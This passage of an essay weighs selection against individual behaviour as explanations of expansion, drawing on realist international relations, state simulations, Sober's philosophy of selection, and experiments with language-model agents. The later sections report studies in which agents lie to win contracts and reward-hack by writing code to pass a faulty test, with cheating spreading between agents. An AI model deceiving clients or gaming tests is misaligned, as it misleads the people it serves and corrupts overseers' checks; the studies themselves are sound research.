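Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even great powers that want only security look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense. A state cannot be certain what its neighbours intend now, let alone what they will intend in twenty years, and it cannot know how much power would be enough to stop them. The safest position is therefore to be so strong that nobody dares to attack. He did not expect this to end in a world empire, because landing an army on a defended shore across an ocean is so hard. He thought the most a state could realistically hope for was to dominate its own region, and that in modern times only the United States had done so.

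The two disagree about whether more power makes a state safer once its neighbours have reacted. If one of four states in a region has 40% of the military power and the others have 20% each, it can beat any one of them and match any two, but it is weaker than all three together. Its extra power protects it if at least one of the three usually stays out, as Mearsheimer would expect, but endangers it if all three reliably combine against it.

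### Whether known security seekers have anything to fear

Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that if every state wants only security, and all of them know this, none has anything to fear and so none has a reason to arm or expand. He argued that theories which seem to derive conflict from the search for security rely on an unstated assumption that some state is an aggressor.

Schweller is right that states that want only security would not expand if they were certain of one another's aims. But suspecting that another state is an aggressor is enough to create a security dilemma, and if attack is easier than defence, even slight suspicion is enough. With the payoffs in the table, a state will expand if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that its neighbour is about to expand.

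Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that states seeking only security can show others that they are not aggressors. For example, a state can leave weak neighbours alone when it could easily conquer them, or commit itself publicly to a peaceful ideology that its own citizens would punish it for abandoning. Aggressors lose more by such restraint, so they are less likely to imitate it. If Kydd is right, the wish for security is a reason not to expand, because a state that takes an easy conquest will alarm other states.

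Kydd later built a formal model of how large a gesture has to be. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested it in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Two players met twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate. In the second meeting, a "benign" player received $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated. For a "hostile" player these two amounts were reversed. Either type received 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. Players did not know each other's type, only the probability *t* that a player was benign. The payoffs in the first meeting were *a* times those in the second.

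With these payoffs, and *t* below one half, the model predicts that benign players will cooperate in the first meeting and hostile ones will not if

2*t* < *a* < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

If the first stakes, *a*, are too low, hostile players also cooperate so that they can cheat when more is at stake, and if they are too high, benign players don't dare to cooperate. *a* has to be between about 0.67 and 2 when a third of players are benign, between 0.2 and 0.25 when a tenth are, and between 0.02 and about 0.0204 when one in a hundred is. So there is always a gesture of the right size, as Kydd claimed, but distrustful players have to choose it very precisely.

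People's behavior in the experiment changed in the directions the model predicted, but they cooperated much less than it predicted. Even when two thirds of players were benign, pairs of benign players both cooperated in the second meeting at most 54% of the time, although the model predicts that they always would. When only a third were benign, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at medium stakes. Benign players who refused to cooperate when it would have benefited them guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

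Yoder and Haynes conclude that rational states need not assume the worst, but that some people do anyway. Refusing to cooperate when a few cents are at stake is very different from seizing a province, and governments may be more careful than students. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that security seekers will recognise each other.

A gesture is also weak evidence of a state's future intentions. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors. Suppose a peaceful neighbour has a 2% chance each year of turning aggressive for good. A state that is certain its neighbour is peaceful today can be only about 78% sure that it will still be peaceful in 12 years, and 55% sure in 30. If attack is easier than defence, this may be a reason to expand now, while the neighbour is still peaceful. If defence is easier, the state can wait and respond if the neighbour changes. Uncertainty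 about the future therefore supports Mearsheimer's conclusion mainly where waiting is dangerous.

### Simulated states that conquer or only defend

The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman simulated competition between aggressive and non-aggressive states, using a model he introduced in 1994 and developed in the book *Emergent Actors* (1997). According to a 2001 review by David Lazer, the model's world is a grid of 20 by 20 small states. Some are predators, and the rest are status quo states, which want only to keep what they have. In each period, every state receives a random amount of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour if the ratio of its total resources to the neighbour's is high enough, and it conquers the neighbour if it also has a large enough advantage where they fight.

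Cederman varied the rules for how states made decisions and how victory was determined. He found that defensive alliances and strong defences, which scholars usually expect to keep the peace, made it more likely that one empire would take over. Both slowed the growth of every predatory state. But once one grew large enough to overcome them, it faced no rival of its own size, because they had kept the others small.

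Strong defences may not prevent expansion. Jervis says that aggression becomes nearly impossible if defence has enough of an advantage, provided that the states are roughly equal in size. In Cederman's model, luck and conquest soon make them unequal.

However, the unprovoked attacks come from predators that Cederman included in the simulation. Without them, nobody would start a war, as Schweller would expect. The simulation shows how a few aggressors can transform a population of security seekers, but not whether security seekers would become aggressors themselves.

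*Meta-Analysis of Social Models* reran the 1994 model and found that the number of states tended to fall in the long run across a wide range of settings. Whether a single empire would form in the real world is less certain. Lazer points out that the model leaves out mountains, seas and ethnic boundaries, and he questions whether a result from hundreds of tiny states applies to a few great powers.

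Conquest can also make further conquest easier. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) describes how a victory strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, which changes what both can do to their other neighbours. This may lead to a chain of conquests that continues until deterrence or the difficulty of projecting power over long distances stops it. Cederman suggests that such chains could explain why, in wars between states from 1820 to 1997, the share of wars above a given number of deaths falls by a factor of only about 2.6 each time that number is ten times higher. He also warns that such a pattern does not by itself prove what caused it.

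*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) describes a later model in which all states are willing to conquer but differ in how strong they think they are. The model usually starts with 50 states on a 30-by-30 grid of provinces. Each state judges its neighbours' strength correctly but may misjudge its own. It attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, as long as it thinks the odds are in its favour. If a state loses its capital, its provinces become independent states that inherit its level of confidence, so the model has heredity as well as variation.

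Most of the 200 runs ended with a single state, and overconfident states became the most common. In one typical run, the surviving strategy was to overestimate one's own resources about fourfold. Many overconfident states attacked stronger neighbours and were destroyed, but a few won several wars in a row and became too large to stop. States that judged their strength correctly fought less often, mostly when stronger neighbours attacked them, and gradually lost their land. Cautious states did better only in runs where states could attack at less than even odds.

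These results count against Waltz's expectation that overreaching states will lose, but the model does not test his argument directly. Waltz expects overreach to fail mainly because other states combine against the overreaching state, and the model has no defensive alliances. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such alliances could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

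### What has happened to real states

Conquest removed many states in earlier periods. Bennett (2022) modelled how large farming states and nomadic confederations expanded, conquered one another and occasionally collapsed across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. To match the historical record, he had to add several advances in warfare and farming that began in particular regions. Which states grew therefore depended on where and when these advances occurred, not just on how ambitious the states were.

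States can also grow by merging. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, a 2024 simulation study, found that war was at least 2.5 times as likely as economic gain to bring states together. It also found that models with only two states tend to overestimate the likelihood of war, compared with models that include a third. This is a reason for caution about the payoff table, which includes only two states.

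Cederman's model predicts that the number of states will fall, but the number has risen since 1945. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half of the states on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but that few have disappeared since the Second World War. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and East Germany later joined West Germany by agreement. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition drove it out within months. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 by 2011, largely because empires broke up.

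Attacking has also become less rewarding. Johnson and colleagues report that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, but most of them since 1945. Conquest still happens. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, for instance, but Ukraine remained a state.

Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest. Nuclear weapons may also explain it, since the threat of retaliation works much like a very strong defence, but many states without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies have survived too. Whatever the cause, there has been little selection by elimination. If one state out of 190 disappeared every ten years, a state would last 1,900 years on average. Waltz observed that states die far less often than firms, which weakens his comparison with a market. States that behave badly can still lose wealth or territory, but they usually survive.

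### Why states are a poor guide to other populations

Luck matters much more among states than among bacteria, because there are only about 200 states, while a flask can hold billions of bacteria. In the earlier example, the faster-growing type started at 1% of the population and needed 471 periods to reach half. One percent of 200 states is two, and a single lost war could remove one of them. If a period for states is a century, 471 periods would take about 47,000 years, much longer than states have existed.

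Real states also pass on their behaviour less reliably than simulated ones. In the model of overconfidence, breakaway provinces inherit the old state's strategy exactly, but a real province may break away because its people reject how the old state behaved. States can also copy one another's methods without any of them disappearing, just as laboratories can adopt a rival's training method. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, for example, other European states adopted versions of Prussia's conscription and general staff.

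Leaders can also change a state's behaviour within a few years, long before selection could. They often learn the wrong lesson. Britain and France learned from the First World War to rely on defence, and in 1940 German tanks broke through their lines. But leaders can sometimes see the security dilemma and negotiate a way around it, which trees competing for light cannot do. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands, so that each would find it harder to attack the other. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

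## Whether the population or the individual system explains the expansion

Japan expanded in the 1930s because its leaders decided to, which did not require more peaceful states to be eliminated first. In Johnson and colleagues' simulation, overconfident states became common because cautious ones lost their land. If we know only that a population is full of expanding members, we cannot tell which process produced them, so we cannot predict what one member would do if its rivals vanished.

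### Sober's classroom

The philosopher Elliott Sober's well-known example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) is a school that admits only children who can already read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular pupil can. Mary, one of the pupils, can read because someone taught her. If the school had admitted everybody, she would read just as well, but some of her classmates would be unable to read.

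Sober argues that natural selection resembles the admission rule because selection can explain why a population consists of individuals with some trait, but not why any one of them has it. In *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, Helgeson (2015) formulates the question as whether selection explains why a particular organism has the trait rather than that same organism lacking it. Sober answers no, because if selection had worked differently enough to remove the trait, that organism would never have existed.

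Karen Neander replied that selection not only sorts existing individuals but, when it acts repeatedly, also helps explain which traits arise. Suppose that a tall tree needs both stiff wood and deep roots, and that each turns up by chance in one plant in a thousand per generation. Selection for stiff wood makes the combination far more likely before any plant has it. If only one plant in a population of 1,000 has stiff wood, the chance that it also gains deep roots in a given generation is one in a thousand. Once selection has spread stiff wood to all 1,000 plants, the chance that at least one of them gains deep roots is about 63%.

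Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, reconstructs Sober's 1995 answer. Sober accepts that selection can explain why a trait arises in a population, but denies that it explains why one individual has it. In his example, each organism has a single parent. An organism with trait G leaves two offspring, which also have G, while one with the alternative trait B leaves none. If selection had favoured B, the parent with G would have left either no offspring or the same offspring with the same trait. In neither case would those two offspring have had B. Sober compares this to ordering at a restaurant, where his sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert, but not why he ends up with cake rather than ice cream.

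Birch objects that Sober's test for a good explanation is too strict. Suppose a dark moth's parents both carried the gene for dark colouring, in a place where pale moths never survive long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the pale gene, they would have died before breeding, and there would have been no pale version of this moth. By Sober's test, then, the parents' genes do not explain the moth's colour, although they obviously help explain it. Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to start from the most plausible story in which the moth is pale and work out which events in the real history would have to change. Those events can include past selection.

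Helgeson points out that both sides need to say what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as the real one. This is easy when someone imagines having taken a different train to work, but much harder when the histories split a hundred generations before the organism was born.

Suppose that in Sober's classroom example, former pupils of the school teach the next generation, and a boy called Tom learns to read from one of them. If the school had admitted and graduated children who couldn't read, Tom might never have learned, but he would still be the same person. The old admission rule therefore helps explain why he can read. Sober's argument works for organisms because an organism owes its existence to its parents, whereas Tom does not owe his to his teachers. Firms are often more like Tom, because a firm that copies its methods from surviving rivals would be the same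 firm with different methods if different rivals had survived.

The case is even clearer when selection acts on the successive states of one system. Arthur argues that explanations by selection can make sense for systems that do not reproduce, including populations of one, though they are not always correct. In the example of the 23-wheel lock, a different rule about which wheels stay put would have made the same lock show a different phrase, so selection among its states passes even Sober's test.

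Flint's tree is an organism, so the dispute fully applies to it. *The ground of optimization*, Flint's essay, defines an optimizing system only by how it moves toward its target set from now on, so the tree would count as one whatever its ancestry. On Sober's view, competition for light explains why the world contains seeds that grow into tall trees, but this tree is tall because of its genes, the soil and the sunlight. On Neander's view, competition also helps explain how such a combination of genes arose.

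Birch gives a reason for wanting both kinds of explanation. Someone could know exactly how a chameleon grows its long, sticky tongue and still be amazed at how well the tongue suits catching insects. The lone tree is puzzling because its tall trunk suits its surroundings poorly. An account of its cells and sap would explain how it builds the trunk, but not why it uses so much wood to raise its leaves when it has no neighbours to shade them. Its ancestors' competition for light explains that very well.

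### Two tests

Helgeson calls the dispute between Sober and Neander conceptual rather than empirical, and no experiment will settle it. Experiments can still show what is currently driving expansion in a population, and two changes to the conditions are especially useful for this.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to stop selection but keep the rivals and the scarce resources, replacing members at random or not at all. If average holdings keep rising, the members themselves must be growing.

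The other test is to hide the competition from the members. Selection continues, but the members get no information about rivals, payoffs or the danger of elimination. If expansion still appears, it does not depend on the members' responses to them.

| Does expansion continue without selection? | Does it appear when competition is hidden? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Some types replace others |
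| Yes | No | Members respond to their rivals |
| Yes | Yes | Members tend to grow, with or without rivals |
| No | No | Selection acts on differences in how members respond to rivals |

Lewontin's RNA strands belong in the top row. They cannot detect anything, so the competition is always hidden from them, and the mutant's share stops rising when someone removes the chemical that gives it an advantage. Flint's tree belongs in the third row because it grows with no selection and no rivals.

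The tests are about what drives expansion now. The tree keeps growing without selection, even though selection may have produced it. A population that has been through a long period of selection could likewise keep expanding after selection stops, so stopping selection is most informative when the experimenter also knows how the members behaved at the start.

### Agents that never learn the rules

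In an October 2026 experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues hid the competition from twenty agents, never telling them how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. Average accuracy still changed, rising from 37% to 94% where wrong answers brought fines and falling to 10% where agents paid for tokens.

The payment rules show how strong the pressure was. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged it one unit per token of output. The average profit per round was therefore

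market with fines: 100 − 500 × (1 − accuracy)

market with token charges: 100 − tokens used

An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even in the market with fines. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it lost 215 units a round on average and went bankrupt in about five rounds. In the market with token charges, an agent that used the initial average of about 310 tokens also lasted about five rounds. Selection was still under way when the experiment ended, since the average agent was still losing 60 units a round even though average use had fallen to 160 tokens.

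The language model that rewrote prompts for new agents might have tended to write careful or short instructions regardless of what the market rewarded. To separate this tendency from selection, Pilgrim and colleagues used their neutral control, which had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, random draws decided which two agents left and whose prompts the model rewrote. Removing two agents a round roughly matched the average turnover in one market (1.99) and exceeded it in the other (0.74). Prompts still varied and new agents still resembled old ones, but an agent's success did not depend on its behaviour.

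Under these conditions, token use rose from 310 to 383 and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both suggest that rewriting made the prompts more elaborate. Compared with this neutral condition, selection clearly lowered accuracy and token use in the market with token charges, and raised accuracy in the market with fines. Token use in the market with fines rose from 312 to 443, the only increase in resource use in either market. The final figure was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so the experiment does not show that selection caused the increase.

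The neutral condition also shows that the size of a lineage can mislead as a measure of expansion. Each founder started with 5% of the population, and by the last round the most successful founder's lineage made up 32% on average, through luck alone. In the market with token charges the figure was 93%, far above the neutral level, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from one founder. But some lineage grows whenever one type replaces another, even if its members don't take more. In this market, members of the most successful lineage used about half as many tokens as the agents at the start.

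The agents inherited only the wording of their prompts. The market with token charges selected for brevity, and by the end its prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The market with fines selected for accuracy, and its prompts contained advice to double-check calculations. The collapse in accuracy where tokens were expensive was a side effect of selection for brevity. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, which came from the model they shared and not from inheritance.

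Whether selection changed any individual agent depends on what counts as the agent, as Helgeson would expect. If the agent is a prompt, selection replaced talkative agents with terse ones, as a new admission rule changes who attends a school. If the agent is the language model, selection among its prompts changed how the same model behaved, which is closer to Tom's case.

Selection still changed the population when the competition was hidden. But the most complete takeover came in the market that rewarded using less, so the experiment is not evidence of expansion.

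### Agents that know the stakes

Agents that know they could die or lose may compete hard without any selection. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents on a 9-by-9 grid with limited food. All ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model. Each turn, an agent used up a fixed amount of food as upkeep and could gather, move, rest, train, trade or attack. Agents that ran out of food died. The prompt described an agent's situation and options but gave no advice on strategy.

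| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk compares the peak in trading at an upkeep of 5 to the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, according to which performance is best under moderate stress. Most of the figures come from a single game, and trading fell after the peak partly because games were shorter. Agents at an upkeep of 7 made 0.4 trades per turn, about twice the rate at an upkeep of 2.

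The attacks are more relevant to competition. Their number fell as upkeep rose, mainly because fewer agents were left to act. Attacks made up about an eighth of all actions when upkeep was lowest and about a tenth when it was highest, so agents attacked about as readily when they needed three and a half times as much food. This suggests that the attacks came mostly from how the model behaves in such a game rather than from the degree of scarcity.

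Nothing about strategy passed from one game to the next, and no agent's success led to more agents like it, so selection among strategies cannot explain the behaviour. Pasichnyk attributes it to the model's training, which he compares to a genetic memory of human strategy. The comparison is loose, because developers did not train the model by copying whichever versions had survived games like this one. But selection may have shaped the behaviour indirectly, since the training text came from people whose ancestors had faced real scarcity.

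In another game, agents could reproduce. Eight could propose to have offspring, another eight could accept or refuse, and offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes. Upkeep was 2, and the game lasted 40 turns on a smaller grid. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had three offspring and never attacked each other. The attempts are the closest thing to expansion in the study. They appeared before selection could have favoured agents that tried to reproduce, and three births are far too few for selection to change anything. It is unclear why the attacks stopped, because the rules, grid size and length of play all changed at once.

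In *Evolving Deception*, agents changed their own instructions. Two agents competed for a client's contract, and each had a private profile of its real skills, prices and deadlines. The client, played by another language model, could see only what the bidders wrote. After a session, one bidder learned whether it had won and what the client thought, and then rewrote its strategy once.

With no instruction about honesty, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Before any rewrite, their output already contained at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions, so the rewrite mostly made existing deception more frequent and more effective.

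The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but its experiment cannot establish that because it had no population in which a rare alternative could spread. Only one of the two bidders revised its strategy, so the results do not show what would happen if both did. Agents kept their own revised instructions but did not pass them to other agents, and there was no selection among agents. The models were already willing to lie before the experiment, so that willingness did not come from inheritance or selection within it.

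Both studies therefore show that competitive behaviour can appear without selection among the agents. Neither hid the competition from the agents, so they cannot show how much of the behaviour was a response to rivals. A bidder with no competitor might have lied just as often to win the contract.

### Users who copy whatever earns more

Selection can also act on agents that already have a strategy for taking resources. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant to play games against other people's assistants. Three language models wrote the strategies, first in words and then as code, under instructions to be either selfish or collective (putting the group's welfare first).

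After each generation of games, every user compared earnings with one other user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same, and could rise to about 73% if the other user had earned far more. In each generation, a user also had a small chance of changing model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran this simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

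One of the games involves a shared resource such as a forest. In each round, a restrained player takes half a share of what is available and an intensive player takes a full share. What remains grows back, up to a limit. If everyone is restrained, the forest recovers completely every time, but if everyone takes a full share in the same round, nothing is left to grow back.

Group size greatly changes how much an intensive player gains. Under the game's rules, with a forest that can hold four units per player, a restrained player among other restrained players collects 40 units over 20 rounds. The results for one player who always takes a full share follow.

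| Players in the group | Intensive player collects | Each restrained player collects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 46 | about 23 |
| 64 | about 79 | about 39 |

In the small group, the intensive player ruins much of the forest and ends up only slightly better off than if it had shown restraint. In the large group, it nearly doubles its income and barely affects its neighbours.

Selection in the simulation followed the same pattern. In one of the other two games, a public fund doubles contributions and divides them equally. In the other, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. Group earnings are given as percentages, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

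| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Group earnings | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If copying had ignored earnings, half of the users would have been collective on average, because random changes favoured neither attitude. By that standard, selection worked strongly against collective users in large groups. Collective users did best in small groups with a shared resource, but selection hardly favoured them even there, as they made up 56% of users.

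The choice of model explains more of that success than the attitude label does. In small groups with a shared resource, 43% of users had collective strategies written by Google's Gemini, and another 41% had selfish ones from the same model. Gemini's collective and selfish strategies for this game differed less than the other models' did, and even groups of four using only its selfish strategies kept the forest in good condition.

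Users who switched inherited a model and an attitude from the user they copied, but drew a new strategy at random from the matching set. Selection acted on earnings. The models wrote all the strategies before the simulation began, so how each model turned a word like "selfish" into code was neither inherited nor selected.

This is the best evidence among these experiments for the premise that systems which take more leave more successors, but it also shows a limit to the resulting expansion. In large groups with a shared resource, users with selfish strategies spread to 81% of the population. They took larger shares, but the total harvest was much smaller, and the groups earned only 15% of the possible range.

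Stopping selection would not restore the forest, because assistants with intensive strategies would keep using them even if users stopped copying one another. The strategies also rely on information about the rules of the game and, in many cases, about how many players showed restraint in the previous round. The expansion of selfish types therefore comes from selection among programs that already steer toward taking more.

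### Cheating that spreads without selection

A behaviour can spread through a population even if no member survives or is copied more than another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in November with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to pass a test.

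Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label showed whether the system had accepted its work. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share who cheated was 12% after three rounds.

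Selection among agents cannot explain the spread of cheating, because no agent went bankrupt, died or left copies of itself, and every agent ran on a model with fixed parameters. The individual agent does not explain it alone either, because the same model behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done. In large teams with an empty record, almost no agents cheated. The population mattered because it gave each agent examples to follow.

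Selection may still have acted on the methods rather than the agents. Lewontin's conditions allow for cultural inheritance, and a method gains an advantage when a label of acceptance leads agents to copy it more often. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat when the record showed it as accepted, and 68% copied it when an added line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A method can spread this way without helping its users survive.

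For such selection to last, agents would have to keep the method and pass it on, and they did so only under some conditions. When the conversation continued with a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. When the networks of 256 moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

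Cheating on a test brought these agents no resources, so the study is not direct evidence about expansion. But it does show a problem with inferring selection from the spread of a behaviour. If a method for acquiring computing power or money spread through a network in the same way, the number of agents using it would rise just as it would if a successful lineage were growing.

### When both explanations are true

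Selection and individual behaviour can both contribute to the same expansion, and arithmetic can separate their shares over a short period. Suppose that half the members of a population each take 10 units a day and the other half each take 20, for an average of 15. A year later, every member takes one unit more, and the higher-taking group has grown to 60% of the population. The average is then 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 21 = 17. It would have been 16 if the two groups had stayed equal in size. One of the two extra units therefore came from members taking more, and the other from the higher-taking group's larger share of the population.

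Separating the two explanations becomes misleading over a longer period if selection acts on the tendency to grow. For example, members of one type might each add two units to their daily take every year, while members of another type add none. When the growing type makes up 10% of the population, the average member adds 0.2 units a year. If selection raises that type's share to 90% and then stops, the average member adds 1.8. Someone who began testing at that point would see expansion continue without selection and attribute all of it to the individuals, but the expansion would be only a ninth as fast if selection had never occurred.

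Pilgrim and colleagues' market with fines shows on a small scale how this can happen. Its agents never learned that accuracy was profitable, but selection, which has no foresight, left prompts with instructions to work step by step and check answers. The resulting agents worked toward accuracy more deliberately. A market that kept whichever agents accumulated the most could similarly fill up with prompts to accumulate, though none of these experiments tested that.

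At the extremes, one explanation accounts for most or all of the expansion. If Omohundro is right that almost any capable planner will gather resources, then members of a population of such planners differ little in that respect, and selection explains little of the expansion. If the members are as simple as RNA, they cannot plan, so selection must explain all of it. Most of the populations discussed here lie between these extremes, with members that can plan to some extent and that differ in what they plan for.

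Hanson's colonists started with many different aims, and selection at the frontier left mainly those who wanted to stay ahead. These colonists would keep expanding if every rival disappeared, or if they never heard about their rivals. Planners who had wanted to expand from the beginning would do the same in both cases, so only a record of what earlier colonists had wanted could distinguish them from colonists left by selection.
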